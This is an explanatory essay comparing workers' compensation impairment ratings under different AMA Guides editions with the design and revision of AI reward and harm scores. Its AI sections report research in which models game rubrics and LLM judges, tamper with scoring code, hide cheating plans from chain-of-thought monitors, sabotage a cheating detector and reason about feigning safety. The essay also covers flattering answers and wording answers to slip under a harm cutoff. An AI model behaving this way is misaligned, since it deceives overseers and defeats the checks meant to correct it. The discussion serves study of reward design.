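England and Wales created a similar incentive in May 2021 with a fixed tariff for whiplash injuries from road accidents. It paid £240 for symptoms lasting up to three months, £495 for three to six months, and £4,215 for 18 months to two years. A few more days of neck pain can therefore double the payment. The tariff covers soft-tissue injuries to the neck, back and shoulder. Judges value a bruised knee from the same crash under their own guidelines, which are usually more generous. In *Hassam v Rabot* (2024), the UK Supreme Court told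 judges to add the two amounts and then reduce the total for any overlap.

A claimant who once mentioned only a sore neck now has a good reason to mention the knee as well. If more claims list knee injuries, some claimants may be inventing them and others may be reporting bruises that used to add too little to be worth reporting, but the number of claims alone can't distinguish the two.

All of this evidence is ambiguous in the same way. In Texas's records, a rating that rises from 14% to 15% after a second examination looks the same whatever the cause. The worker may have faked weakness, which is fraud. A lawyer may have sent the worker to a doctor known for generous ratings, which breaks no rule. Or the second doctor may have corrected a mistake by ordering a nerve test that an earlier doctor skipped and finding damage.

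Documenting an injury can be close to advocating for the patient. Khoury's article advises family doctors in NSW that a record of specific events, symptoms and their effects on work may help a patient more than a note of "work stress". This is sound advice for a patient with a real injury, but it also shows everyone else which details help a claim under the new law.

### How models exploit a score

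Rubrics, the checklists that AI graders use, leave plenty of room for reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learned to begin its answers by praising the user's question and to describe how good those answers were. The grader rewarded both habits. The researchers found these habits by reading answers with suspiciously high scores, then added a rubric that penalized them.

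*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme case, in which an AI grader marked a model's answers right or wrong by comparing them with reference solutions. During training, the answers shrank to stock openings such as "Let's solve this problem step by step", with no solution after them, and the grader still marked them correct. Some graders even accepted a lone colon. California's appeals board had a milder version of this problem with the word "synergy", and dealt with it by asking doctors for their reasoning.

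AI models game a score more often when they can see how it is calculated. METR, an organization that tests AI models, found in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 tampered with the scoring or took another illegitimate shortcut in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of AI research tasks, but in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at a broader set of software tasks. METR thinks the rates differ mainly because the model could read the whole scoring program in the research tasks. A published rating schedule has the same weakness. Keeping the schedule secret would be worse for injured workers, though, because they need to be able to check their ratings.

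A written chain of reasoning can help reveal how a model got its score. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied a model that had learned to pass coding tests by making the program quit before the tests ran. A second model that read its reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only its actions. The researchers then penalized the model for reasoning about cheating. After enough of this training, it still cheated but no longer wrote down the plan. A strict rule about doctors' wording might similarly change their reports more than their ratings.

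### Wider effects of learning to cheat

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic's MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues in November 2025, presents evidence that learning to cheat on coding tests can affect more than a model's coding. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to such cheating. One trick was to make the program exit with a code that the test system read as success.

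The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to do worse on tests unrelated to coding scores, and it did two things nobody had trained it to do. When the researchers asked it to help build a tool for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, half of its responses included private reasoning about pretending to be safe.

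Ordinary safety training on chat conversations only partly fixed this. The model behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved in some longer tasks where it acted on its own. Changing the instructions worked better. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated almost every time, but the wider misbehavior fell by 75–90%. They suggest that a model learns from ordinary text to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and that permission weakens the association.

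The experiment shows that the effect can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does, because the researchers chose tasks that a model could cheat on and supplied descriptions of the tricks. However, the tasks came from real training, and developers do accidentally leave in flaws that allow cheating.

### A cutoff or a graded penalty

A developer can discourage harmful answers by subtracting a fixed penalty from any answer whose harm score reaches a cutoff, or by subtracting a penalty that grows with the score. If harm scores run from 0 to 1, the first rule might subtract 10 points from any answer at 0.5 or above, and the second might subtract 10 times the harm score from every answer.

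| Answer | Helpfulness | Harm score | Reward with cutoff | Reward with graded penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety advice | 5 | 0.10 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Details, just under the cutoff | 7 | 0.49 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Details, just over the cutoff | 7 | 0.51 | −3 | 1.9 |
| Full instructions | 9 | 0.90 | −1 | 0.0 |

With the cutoff, training favors the answer at 0.49, so answers should bunch just below 0.5, as Dutch disability percentages did below their thresholds. Rewording an answer to move it from 0.51 to 0.49 raises its score by 10 points, even if the answer is no safer. The full instructions also score higher than the answer just over the cutoff, because the penalty doesn't increase with harm above the cutoff.

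The graded penalty ranks the four answers from least to most harmful, and the same change of wording gains only 0.2 points. But as with any weighted sum, enough extra helpfulness can outweigh the harm. If the full instructions had a helpfulness score of 14, they would earn 5.0 and beat the general advice. Under the cutoff they would earn 4, less than either the general advice or the answer at 0.49.

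Random error in the harm score softens a cutoff. If the grader's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, an answer whose true harm is 0.45 will score above the 0.5 cutoff about 16% of the time, for an average penalty of 1.6 points. Training would then favor answers some distance below the cutoff. But if the grader always scores politely worded instructions 0.1 too low, the model can learn to write polite answers with a true harm of 0.59, above the cutoff.

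The graded penalty spreads the reward for exploiting such a blind spot across more answers, but it doesn't reduce the average reward. Suppose true harm scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and polite wording lowers each score by 0.1, even if the result is negative. Under the graded penalty, every answer gains 1 point. Under the cutoff, the tenth of answers that drop below 0.5 gain 10 points each and the rest gain nothing, so the average gain is also 1 point.

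Texas could phase in its supplement the same way, paying a tenth of it at a rating of 11%, two tenths at 12%, and all of it at 20%. Each point in that range would be worth $58 a week to the worker without earnings, whereas now a point is worth either nothing or $580. More workers would have a reason to dispute their ratings, but each would have less money at stake, and many would decide that the gain didn't justify another examination and several months of waiting.

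A training algorithm doesn't face that cost. It compares many answers anyway, so it can reinforce a small advantage as well as a large one. Some algorithms, such as GRPO, even remove the difference in size by dividing rewards by their spread. If GRPO compares only the answers at 0.49 and 0.51, it gives them advantages of 0.71 and −0.71 under either rule. The graded penalty helps only when the group also contains much safer or much worse answers, because the effect of a trivial change of wording is then small by comparison.

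## Revising the scale after people depend on it

Legislatures set payments and thresholds with a particular schedule in mind. If the schedule later changes but the payment rule doesn't, the same injury can bring a different payment. States have adopted new editions of the AMA Guides at different times, and some have refused to adopt them. Douglas Martin, a doctor in Sioux City, Iowa, rates Iowa patients under the fifth edition, Nebraska patients under the sixth and South Dakota patients under the fourth, according to Claims Journal's *AMA Using More Open Process to Update Impairment Guides* (2021). Martin co-chairs the panel that revises the Guides and would like every state to use the same version.

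### One neck injury under three editions

The choice of edition made an unusually large difference for the injury in *Johnson v. U.S. Food Service*, a Kansas Court of Appeals case. In October 2015 Howard Johnson, a delivery driver, hurt his neck while trying to free a frozen trailer door. Two herniated discs were pressing on his spinal cord. Harold Hess, a neurosurgeon, removed them and fused the vertebrae with donor bone and a metal plate. Johnson returned to work three months after the operation but still had symptoms.

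Hess rated him at 6% under the sixth edition and noted that the rating would have been 25% under the fourth. Another doctor, Preston Brent Koprivica, testified that the rating for such an injury was at least 25% under every edition before the sixth.

The fifth edition kept the fourth's spine categories but let doctors measure range of motion instead in some circumstances, according to the Kentucky Education and Labor Cabinet. The sixth edition stopped using range of motion for the spine because its editors no longer considered it a reliable sign of lasting loss. It also usually adds nothing for an operation, because the rating depends on the condition and the outcome. Johnson's nerves had recovered, which supported a low rating, but two segments of his neck would never move again.

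The editions also differ in what they measure. The fourth edition counts work and physical demands such as lifting, climbing and carrying as "activities of daily living." The sixth edition's list, as the Kansas court read it, covers self-care such as bathing, dressing and sleeping. A driver who can dress but can no longer unload a truck therefore has fewer limitations that count under the sixth edition.

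Ratings for most injuries changed less than Johnson's. In *Comparative Analysis of AMA Guides Ratings by the Fourth, Fifth, and Sixth*, Brigham, Uejo and colleagues (2010) applied all three editions to the same 200 case files.

| Average rating | Fourth edition | Fifth edition | Sixth edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 cases | 5.5% | 6.3% | 4.8% |
| Spine diagnoses with surgery (15) | 13.3% | 20.1% | 9.5% |
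| Spine diagnoses without surgery (71) | 3.5% | 3.8% | 3.0% |

Some ratings went up in the sixth edition. Of 58 diagnoses rated 0% under the fifth edition, 41 received a rating under the sixth, averaging 1%, mostly for back or neck pain without a specific cause. In a state that pays by the percentage, switching from the fifth edition to the sixth greatly reduces payments to a few workers who have had spine surgery and slightly raises them for many workers with lingering pain.

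### From whole editions to yearly updates

The American Medical Association's editorial panel now revises the sixth edition a few chapters at a time, and the association has not published a seventh. The first changes were due in April 2021, according to a board report by the American Medical Association (2021), and Luintel and Hinojosa list those that followed. The panel revised the mental health chapter in 2021, the two introductory chapters in 2022, the chapters on the nervous system and on the ear, nose and throat in 2023, and those on the limbs and spine in 2024. In December 2025 it updated the lung chapter and revised the ear, nose and throat chapter again.

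The Guides now exist only online. The American Medical Association's *AMA Guides® are changing* promises annual updates and invites anyone to propose one. Small revisions are easier to examine than a new book, and the AMA can revise one chapter without waiting for the others. But "the sixth edition" no longer means a single set of rules. Two states that require it can rate the same depression differently if one uses the 2008 text and the other uses the 2021 revision.

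### Measuring the effect of a new edition

Dutch assessors all switched from the fifth edition to the sixth at the same time, so researchers could compare ratings from before and after the change. *Impairment rating of injured workers depends on the when and where* (Depko, 2018) compares the ratings of 249 injured workers whom doctors at an Amsterdam center had examined in 2011 and 2012. The median rating was 7% for the 131 people assessed under the fifth edition and 4% for the 118 assessed under the sixth. The two groups had similar injuries but were different people, so some of the gap could reflect who happened to come in before and after the switch.

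Texas avoided that problem by rating the same injuries again. For the state's 2026 study, five experienced reviewers applied the 2024 version of the sixth edition to claims that doctors had rated in 2022 under the fourth edition. Across 363 cases, the average rating fell from 5.4% to 3.8%. The new rating was lower in 59% of cases, higher in 30% and unchanged in 11%. Spine ratings fell by about half, from 5.1% to 2.6%, while ratings for arms and legs fell from 4.5% to 3.8%.

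Ten of the 22 cases rated at 15% or more, the threshold for supplemental benefits, fell below it under the sixth edition, and no case moved up across it. If Texas adopts the sixth edition and leaves the threshold at 15%, it will tighten eligibility for the supplement without a legislative vote to do so.

Luintel and Hinojosa estimate that the sixth edition would have cut impairment benefits by $42.83 million for workers whose last examination was in 2022. The calculation extends the average drop among sampled claims that had drawn these benefits, 1.72 points, to all 13,986 such claims. Each point is worth three weeks of benefits, which averaged $593.54 a week:

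1.72 × 3 × $593.54 × 13,986 ≈ $42.83 million.

That is about $3,060 per worker, or 31% of all the impairment benefits these workers received. A separate estimate that supplemental benefits would fall by about $185,250 a week is much less reliable. It is $741 a week multiplied by the 250 workers who would miss the 15% threshold, but most workers who reach 15% never collect the supplement.

The study's largest weakness is that the reviewers relied on old reports and did not examine any patients. Doctors had written those reports to meet the fourth edition's requirements. The sixth edition also requires information about how well the patient functions, which a doctor in 2022 had little reason to record in the form it specifies. Luintel and Hinojosa acknowledge that missing details may have made the new ratings too low.

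The comparison also mixes a change of edition with a change of doctor. The old rating came from the doctor who had examined the worker, and the new one was the average of the reviewers' ratings. The reviewers did not rate the cases again under the fourth edition. In the large review described earlier, Brigham's reviewers checked fifth-edition ratings and lowered the average by ten points without changing the edition. The Texas reviewers might also have given lower ratings than the original doctors under the fourth edition.

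The choice of cases biases the result in the same direction. The state left out claims rated 0% unless they involved the spine, and half of those 24 spine claims rose from 0% to between 1% and 4%. Some of the excluded sprains elsewhere in the body would probably have risen too.

All three problems probably exaggerate the fall. Still, each of the five reviewers gave lower ratings on average than the original doctors, and the Dutch examinations also produced lower ratings under the sixth edition. Moving from the fourth edition to the sixth would very likely reduce Texas ratings, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

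### Whether lower ratings are more accurate

The American Medical Association argues that medicine has improved. If surgeons now treat carpal tunnel syndrome or replace a knee with better results than in 1993, patients have less impairment afterward, and a table from 1993 overstates their loss. Its editors also argue that surgery is supposed to help. Under the older approach, a patient could receive a higher rating for having had an operation, even a successful one.

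The pattern of changes fits this account fairly well. When Brigham and colleagues excluded the diagnoses affected by the new rules on spinal surgery, carpal tunnel release and joint replacement, the average rating was 3.2% under the fourth edition and 3.4% under the sixth. The editors had made large cuts for particular diagnoses rather than lowering ratings across the board.

But a targeted cut can still be wrong. Hess, who had been fusing necks since 1988, testified that the technique had not changed apart from the metal plates introduced in the 1990s, and that he still expected the same results. Between 20% and 30% of patients like his needed another operation within ten years, because fusing one part of the neck wears out the discs next to it. Koprivica agreed that no advance in treatment justified the lower rating. Both men were testifying in a worker's case, but Hess's claim about technique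 is specific enough that other surgeons could contradict it if it were wrong.

Medical progress does not easily explain the fifth edition's ratings. When the same case files were rated under each edition, the average for operated spines rose from 13.3% under the fourth (1993) to 20.1% under the fifth (2000), then fell to 9.5% under the sixth (2008). Treatment did not get much worse and then much better over those years. Brigham and colleagues, who defend the later decrease, concede that average ratings had risen from the fourth edition to the fifth "without clear scientific rationale".

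Spieler made a broader complaint at a 2010 U.S. House hearing. She welcomed the sixth edition's promise to measure how patients function, but found that their answers about daily activities could change the rating only slightly, within a range already set by the diagnosis.

A fair test would compare each edition's ratings with workers' later outcomes, as RAND did with earnings in California. If workers with neck fusions lose about as much pay as other workers with 25% ratings, the cut to 6% was a mistake. Neither the Texas study nor the comparison by Brigham and colleagues examined earnings. The Texas study nonetheless attributes the lower ratings to outdated treatment protocols in the old edition, relying largely on the American Medical Association's own statements. Its data show that the two editions produce different ratings, but can't show whether the fourth edition was the more accurate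 one.

### Iowa declines the new edition

The evidence did not settle which percentages were right, so much of the argument was about who had chosen them. In 2008, Iowa set up a task force to decide whether to adopt the sixth edition. Its members included two lawyers who usually represented workers, two who usually represented the other side, and two former state officials, according to testimony by Godfrey (2010), the state's workers' compensation commissioner. They voted 7–1 against adoption, and Iowa kept the fifth edition.

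The task force was troubled by how the book had been produced. The American Medical Association declined to tell it who had written the chapters. The magazine In These Times, which was sharply critical of the new edition, later obtained a list of the writers. Christopher Brigham was the senior contributing editor and had co-written five of the 17 chapters, including the one on the spine. The task force reported that he appeared to have assigned many of the values himself, rather than by consensus.

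Brigham was not paid for this. He chaired Impairment Resources, a company that sold services for reducing impairment payouts, and the American Medical Association commissioned the same company to carry out the comparison of 200 cases. This does not prove that the new percentages were too low, and the task force was relying on what people involved had told it. But when a number is supported only by expert agreement, it matters a great deal whether the experts did agree and who would gain from the result.

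### Pennsylvania and the "most recent edition"

Pennsylvania law once required doctors to rate impairment using "the most recent edition" of the Guides. Once a worker had received total disability benefits for 104 weeks, the employer could request a rating, and a worker rated below 50% moved to partial disability benefits, which last for a limited time. Mary Ann Protz, who injured a knee in 2007, was rated at 10% under the sixth edition. She argued that the legislature had given a private association the power to change the law.

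The state's Supreme Court agreed in June 2017 and struck down the whole rating provision (Justia, *Protz v. Workers Compensation Appeals Board (majority)*). Under the old wording, a new edition took effect in Pennsylvania without any official having read it. In a concurrence, *Protz, M., Aplt. v. WCAB (Derry Area SD)*, Saylor (2017) objected to adopting future medical texts, at least where no legislative or administrative body keeps reviewing them. That leaves open whether a state could accept updates if its own officials approved each one.

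The legislature chose a fixed text instead. Act 111, passed in October 2018, requires the second printing of the sixth edition, from April 2009. It also lowered the threshold for staying on total disability from 50% to 35%, which helps the most severely injured workers but would have made no difference to Protz. The Pennsylvania Medical Society's *AMA Guides to the Evaluation of Permanent Impairment 6th edition* (2021) reminded doctors to keep using the 2009 printing after the American Medical Association began its updates.

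Sherri Connelly then challenged the law for the opposite reason, arguing that a version nobody updates may become obsolete. She had injured her left wrist and arm in January 1994, and a doctor rated her impairment at 5% in May 2023. McCullough (2026), in *Connelly v. Keystone Home Health Service*, rejected her argument for the Commonwealth Court on August 31, 2026, reasoning that a legislature may adopt an existing set of standards as its own, even if it might have chosen better ones.

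Connelly also objected that the state was applying a 2018 law to a 1994 injury. The court followed earlier decisions holding that workers have no fixed right to the benefits calculated when they were hurt, because the law has always allowed benefits to change. An injured person in Pennsylvania can therefore plan around a payment for decades and still lose part of it when the rating method changes.

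### Kansas and the 6% rating

Kansas switched from the fourth edition to the sixth for injuries on or after January 1, 2015, nine months before Johnson hurt his neck. His 6% rating was worth about $14,800, whereas a 25% rating would have been worth about $61,700.

The lower rating also ruled out a possible future claim for Johnson. Kansas workers who lose earnings can seek additional "work disability" benefits, but only if their impairment exceeds 7.5%. The legislature set that threshold in 2011, when doctors still used the fourth edition. Johnson would have easily exceeded it under that edition, but under the new one he could not claim the benefits even if his neck later forced him to stop driving. Kansas did not adjust its threshold when it changed the scale, although Pennsylvania had done so when it rewrote its law.

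In August 2018 the Kansas Court of Appeals struck down the switch. It reasoned that workers had given up the right to sue in exchange for compensation, and that after years of cuts the sixth edition had made the exchange inadequate. The court said ratings were 40% to 70% lower under the sixth edition than under the fourth, and Johnson's own rating fell even further. But the average fell by only 12% in the comparison by Brigham and colleagues, so the court's figure describes injuries in general poorly. Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge the same year (Claims Journal, 2021).

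The Kansas Supreme Court reversed the decision on January 8, 2021. According to WorkCompWriter's *Kansas Supreme Court Says Use of 6th Edition of AMA Guides* (2021), the court read "based on the sixth edition" to mean that the book is only a "starting point". The rating must still rest on competent medical evidence, as it always had, so the legislature had not changed the legal standard. The court still affirmed the compensation board, according to vLex's *Appellate Decisions*, so Johnson's award stayed at 6%, although his own surgeon had testified that 25% was a more accurate rating.

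Both sides saw something to like in the ruling. In Sunflower State Journal's *Supreme Court upholds workers comp changes*, the state's chamber of commerce calls it a "big victory", while a lawyer who lobbies for the unions says it "mandates flexibility". WorkCompWriter was less impressed. A surgeon friend had described his own practice as "I use the 6th Edition, unless I don't", and WorkCompWriter wondered whether a doctor could start with the sixth edition and then prefer the fourth edition's answer.

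Kansas courts later held that nobody may choose between the editions or blend their percentages. But in *Garcia v. Tyson Fresh Meats, Inc.* (2022), the Kansas Court of Appeals refused to accept a 3% rating from a doctor who seemed to have relied on the sixth edition alone, and it sent the case back for a fuller assessment.

Three doctors had rated Guadalupe Garcia, the worker in that case, under both editions.

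| Doctor | Fourth edition | Sixth edition |
|---|---|---|
| Estivo | 5% | 3% |
| Fluter | 18% | 19% |
| Pratt | 8% | 2% |

Different doctors' ratings under the sixth edition varied by as much as 17 points, while each doctor's own rating changed by no more than six points between editions. One case proves little, but a legislature that wants similar workers to receive similar payments may do more by training and checking doctors than by choosing the right edition.

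### When an AI reward or harm score changes

AI developers revise their scores far more often than states revise schedules, and usually without a public hearing. Changing the reward can quickly alter a product, as it did in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made ChatGPT more flattering.

A new rubric changes the score that the same answer receives. The rubric against praise described earlier, for example, would lower the score of an answer that opened with a compliment. Anyone watching only the average reward could mistake the drop for a decline in quality.

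Written specifications work less directly. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the short list of principles it had published for Claude in 2023 with a much longer constitution that explains its reasons. When an AI judge ranks answers using such a document, new wording can change the ranking even if the developers leave the training algorithm alone. Comparisons made under the old wording may also remain in the training data. A reward model fitted to both sets then has the same problem as one fitted to judges with different criteria, except that here the criteria vary by date.

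OpenAI has also revised its scale for AI harms. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, graded risks, including persuasion, as low, medium, high or critical. In 2024 OpenAI rated its GPT-4o model a medium risk overall because of its persuasiveness. The April 2025 version of the framework kept only the top two grades and stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category. GPT-4o's rating has no equivalent on the new scale, so readers can't use the two frameworks to tell whether later models posed more or less danger from persuasion.

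### Why the numbers from two versions do not match

Scores from an old and a new reward model can't be compared directly, because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. If the old model gives answers A and B scores of 2 and 1, and the new one gives them 5 and 4, the rise in A's score means nothing, and the models agree completely because both put A one point above B.

Developers can remove that difference by giving the same reference answer a score of 0 in both versions, but the size of the gaps may still differ. If the new judges are more consistent, the new model will put the same two answers further apart. This affects training as well as reporting. With β as the weight on the usual penalty for drift,

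training score = r − β × drift.

If a new reward model doubles every difference in the reward r and developers leave the penalty weight β unchanged, this has the same effect as halving β. The language model will drift further from its starting point, although nobody decided to loosen the penalty. The same problem arises if a filter keeps blocking answers at 0.5 after a new classifier shifts the scores. Kansas made this mistake when it kept its 7.5% threshold after the rating scale changed.

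### Scoring a fixed set of cases again

The remedy is to do what Texas did and apply both versions to the same cases. A developer can keep a set of answers from the old AI model, collect answers from the new model to the same requests, and run the old and new scorers on all of them. The average harm scores might look like this:

| | Old scorer | New scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's answers | 0.20 | 0.14 |
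| New model's answers | 0.17 | 0.12 |

A company that compared last year's published figure with this year's would report a fall from 0.20 to 0.12, or 40%. But the old answers score only 0.14 under the new scorer. When the same scorer is used for both models, the new model improves by 0.02 or 0.03, and the rest of the fall comes from changing the scorer.

METR, the testing organization, took this approach in January 2026 with a measure of ability. It expanded the set of tasks it uses to estimate how long a task AI models can complete, and re-estimated older models' results on the new set. Otherwise, a jump between two models' results could have come from the change in tasks.

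A developer who replaces a scorer should check how many answers moved in each direction and which ones crossed a cutoff, as well as comparing averages. The old and new scorers could have the same average even if the new one is stricter about rude jokes and more lenient about poisons. Averages were inadequate in Texas for the same reason. Multiplying every fourth-edition rating by 0.7 would reproduce the fall in the average, but it would lower the ratings of the 30% of workers whose ratings rose under the newer edition.

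Rescoring old cases can also expose mistakes in the old version. When two members of the AMA's panel rated the 19 spine examples for *Comparative Analysis of Spine and Pelvis Impairment Rating Using the AMA Guides*, they found that the 2008 book listed 11% for one example when its own rules gave 10%.

A fixed set of saved answers becomes less useful as models change. Answers saved in 2025 can't contain a trick that a model first learned in 2026, so two scorers may agree on every saved answer but disagree about what the current model writes. Developers can add recent answers at each revision while keeping the old ones for continuity. They also need to keep the set out of training, because a scorer that has learned those answers may do worse on others.

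Developers who use another company's model as a judge face the same choice as Pennsylvania. They can use whatever version is current, but then the supplier may change their reward in the middle of an experiment. Or they can name a dated version, which keeps scores comparable but also keeps every known fault until someone replaces it. If they score a fixed set of answers with both versions, they can see what a new version would change before they adopt it. To learn whether the change is an improvement, they still need evidence from outside both versions, such as careful human review of the answers on which the two disagree.

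## Exceptions, separate scores and hard limits

A new edition of the rating tables changes the rating for everyone with a given injury, but some workers fit the tables badly under any edition. California lets those workers argue for a different number. Ontario chose to pay for impairment and lost earnings separately, so that no single percentage had to represent both. AI researchers have also tried separate scores, and limits on harm that a high helpfulness score can't offset.

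### A truck driver at 17% or 58%

In November 2004, Mario Almaraz, a California truck driver, felt a pop in his lower back while pulling a tarp onto his trailer. After surgery, a doctor acceptable to both sides rated his whole person impairment at 12% under the fifth edition of the AMA Guides. The doctor also limited him to light work without prolonged sitting. Almaraz had said that in his job he worked shifts of 8 to 12 hours, sat for 80% of that time, and moved drums weighing up to 1,500 pounds. He became an instructor at a truck-driving school.

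In the Workers' Compensation Appeals Board case *Mario Almaraz v. Environmental Recovery Services*, both sides agreed that the injury would rate 17% under California's 2005 schedule and 58% under the 1997 one. The 1997 schedule let raters convert a work restriction directly into a percentage. The 2005 schedule started with AMA percentages, which don't account for work, and only then adjusted them for earning capacity, occupation and age. The judge deducted a fifth of the 17% for earlier injuries and wear in the spine, which left 14%.

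The 41-point gap doesn't prove that 17% was too low. The legislature adopted the AMA Guides in 2004 both to cut costs and to make ratings more consistent, so it expected lower ratings. Still, a driver who can't sit for long has lost his occupation, and his impairment rating would have been the same 12% if he could sit all day.

The board heard his case together with that of Joyce Guzman, a school secretary with carpal tunnel syndrome in both wrists. Her doctor rated each arm at 3% under the Guides, which came to a permanent disability of 12%. But he also estimated that she had lost a quarter of her capacity for gripping, typing and similar tasks. The Guides value a whole arm at 60% of a person, so a quarter of an arm would be

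0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15, or 15%.

With 15% for each arm, her disability would have been 39%. The doctor conceded that the Guides did not authorize this calculation. The trial judge refused to use it because the doctor had given no supporting data and seemed to believe that the Guides underrated the condition in general.

### Two rulings in seven months

California law treats the schedule as "prima facie evidence" of disability, so a rating stands unless someone proves it wrong. On February 3, 2009, the board ruled that a party could rebut an AMA rating by showing that the resulting award would be "inequitable, disproportionate, and not a fair and accurate measure" of the disability. A judge could then consider medical opinions from outside the Guides. But the board barred any return to the pre-2005 schedules, however fair the result might seem, so Almaraz could not use them to claim his 58%.

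The insurer in his case asked the board to reconsider. On September 3 a 4–3 majority dropped the fairness test. Bradford & Barthel, the law firm that represented Guzman's employer, quotes the majority as saying that "a 'fairness' standard is not a true standard at all", because judges would disagree about what was fair. Under the new test, a worker or an employer has to show that a different chapter, table or method in the Guides describes the impairment more accurately. The doctor can use any chapter, table or method within the "four corners" of the Guides but can't go outside them. The three dissenters preferred the February test.

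The California Court of Appeal's *Milpitas Unified School District v. Workers' Compensation Appeals Board* (2010) upheld the September ruling. Guzman's employer had argued that doctors must apply the AMA Guides as written. The court agreed, but noted that the Guides' editors tell doctors to use clinical judgment and describe the percentages as consensus estimates, some based on little research. The legislature had required ratings to "incorporate" those percentages, and the court refused to read "incorporate" as "apply exclusively".

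Employers' groups warned that if a back injury made lifting difficult, a doctor could take a percentage from the hernia chapter, although the patient had no hernia, and call the result more accurate. The court answered that judges must reject a rating if the doctor found it by hunting through the book for a better number. A doctor who departs from the usual table must give facts and reasoning, and the court expected judges to follow the chapter on the injured body part in most cases.

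The four-corners rule limits where a percentage can come from, but not how large it can be. The court noticed that if the chapter on an injured body part describes a patient badly, the best evidence may be outside the book, since the other chapters mostly concern different organs. It therefore allowed doctors to cite standard texts and recent research when explaining their ratings. It did not decide whether Guzman deserved more than 12%, but wrote that a judge should reject a higher rating if the rules for carpal tunnel syndrome adequately covered her condition.

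The state's Supreme Court declined to review either case. Insurance Journal (2011) quotes an employers' spokesman who expected costs to keep rising and wanted other ways to "restore the predictability" of the 2004 reform.

### What the exception cost

CWCI, a research institute for insurers, warned that the board's 2009 rulings left every part of the schedule open to challenge. It expected more litigation over low ratings and more attempts to raise high ratings to the level that qualifies a worker for a life pension.

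WCIRB (2012), the insurers' rating bureau, later compared its predictions with what happened. Its figures also cover *Ogilvie*, another 2009 ruling, which let workers challenge the schedule's standard adjustment for lost earning capacity. The bureau had predicted that the rulings would raise permanent disability benefits by about 20% and insurers' legal and claim-handling costs by 9%. Settlements then rose by about 12%, from which the bureau inferred a rise of about 25% in permanent disability benefits. The state's rating data suggested a smaller increase of 8% to 17%, due mainly to *Almaraz* and *Guzman*. Legal and handling costs rose roughly as predicted, but the bureau could not separate the effect of the rulings from other causes.

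The bureau guessed that *Ogilvie* accounted for a fifth of the increase in benefits and a third of the increase in legal and handling costs. That would mean Almaraz and Guzman raised benefits by 16% and costs by 6%, while *Ogilvie* raised benefits by 4% and costs by 3%. So for each dollar of benefits it pays, an exception based on one person's future earnings may cost much more to dispute than one based on another table in the same book. This is plausible because a dispute over future earnings requires both sides to forecast what the worker would have earned. The 2012 law removed the adjustment that *Ogilvie* had opened to challenge, but left the Guzman exception in place.

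These figures don't establish whether ratings became more accurate. Benefits would have risen if doctors corrected ratings that were too low or if they learned which tables paid more. Bradford & Barthel claimed that doctors misapplied the Guides in 81% of the reports it evaluated, but like Brigham's reviewers, the firm probably saw mostly ratings that somebody doubted. A better test would use the method RAND had already developed to compare workers' later earnings with both their standard and their exceptional ratings.

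The court described the exception as one for "complex or extraordinary cases". But the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Quality Assurance Checklist* for medical reports has a standing heading for an "Almaraz-Guzman analysis", right after the one for the AMA rating. If doctors consider a second rating in every report, the exception adds work even to claims that the ordinary table rates adequately.

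### A rating between two categories

Kentucky's Supreme Court allowed a smaller departure from the AMA Guides on October 22, 2026. Ferreri (2026), in *Ky. Top Court Upholds Impairment Rating Despite Minor Deviation from AMA Guides*, describes the case of Nathan O'Bannon, who had mined coal underground for ten years. One doctor rated his neck, lower back and each knee at 10%, and his shoulders and wrists at 4% each, for a combined 40%. The company's doctor rated him at 0%. An administrative judge accepted the 40% and tripled his benefits because he could not return to underground work.

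The fifth edition of the Guides has no 10% rating for a neck, because category II ends at 8% and category III starts at 15%. Kentucky's Court of Appeals held that the Guides did not support the doctor's opinion. WorkCompCentral's *Court Partially Overturns Award for Coal Miner's Injuries* (2025) reports that the court also objected that the judge had accepted joint ratings for both shoulders and both wrists without a finding for each. The Supreme Court upheld the doctor's rating. It reasoned that an opinion must be "grounded in" the Guides, which requires general conformity rather than strict adherence. It also found that no competing medical evidence had shown the doctor's opinion to be unsound.

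Kentucky's exception should take less work to use than California's, because the doctor doesn't need a second analysis and small departures stand unless another doctor shows they were wrong. It also corrects a defect in the table, since the severity of a neck injury can fall between the 8% and 15% ratings. But the court measured the departure in percentage points, and near a threshold like the one in Texas, even one point can be worth a lot of money.

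### Separate payments for impairment and earnings

An exception replaces one percentage with another, and the new percentage still has to represent all of the worker's losses. Ontario dropped that requirement for injuries from January 1990. It had previously paid lifetime pensions based on a clinical rating. Paul Weiler, a law professor who reviewed the system, recommended two awards instead, one for the impairment and one for lost earnings.

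The impairment award was a lump sum. For a 45-year-old, it equaled the AMA percentage times C$45,000. That base was C$1,000 higher for each year under 45, up to C$65,000, and C$1,000 lower for each year over 45, down to C$25,000. The earnings award was 90% of the gap between the worker's take-home pay before the injury and what the worker could earn afterward.

Suppose a bookkeeper and a warehouse worker, both 45, have back injuries rated at 5%. Each gets a lump sum of 0.05 × C$45,000 = C$2,250. The bookkeeper returns at full pay and gets nothing more. The warehouse worker's take-home pay falls from C$600 a week to C$400, so the second award adds C$180 a week. If the schedule undervalued backs relative to knees, the mistake would affect only the lump sum.

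The split created a new dispute over what each worker could earn. When a worker had no job, officials chose a suitable occupation and counted its wage as if the worker were earning it. Workers objected that they were losing benefits because of jobs nobody had offered them. Officials also had to review the estimates after about two and five years, a step they had not needed for a pension tied to a fixed rating.

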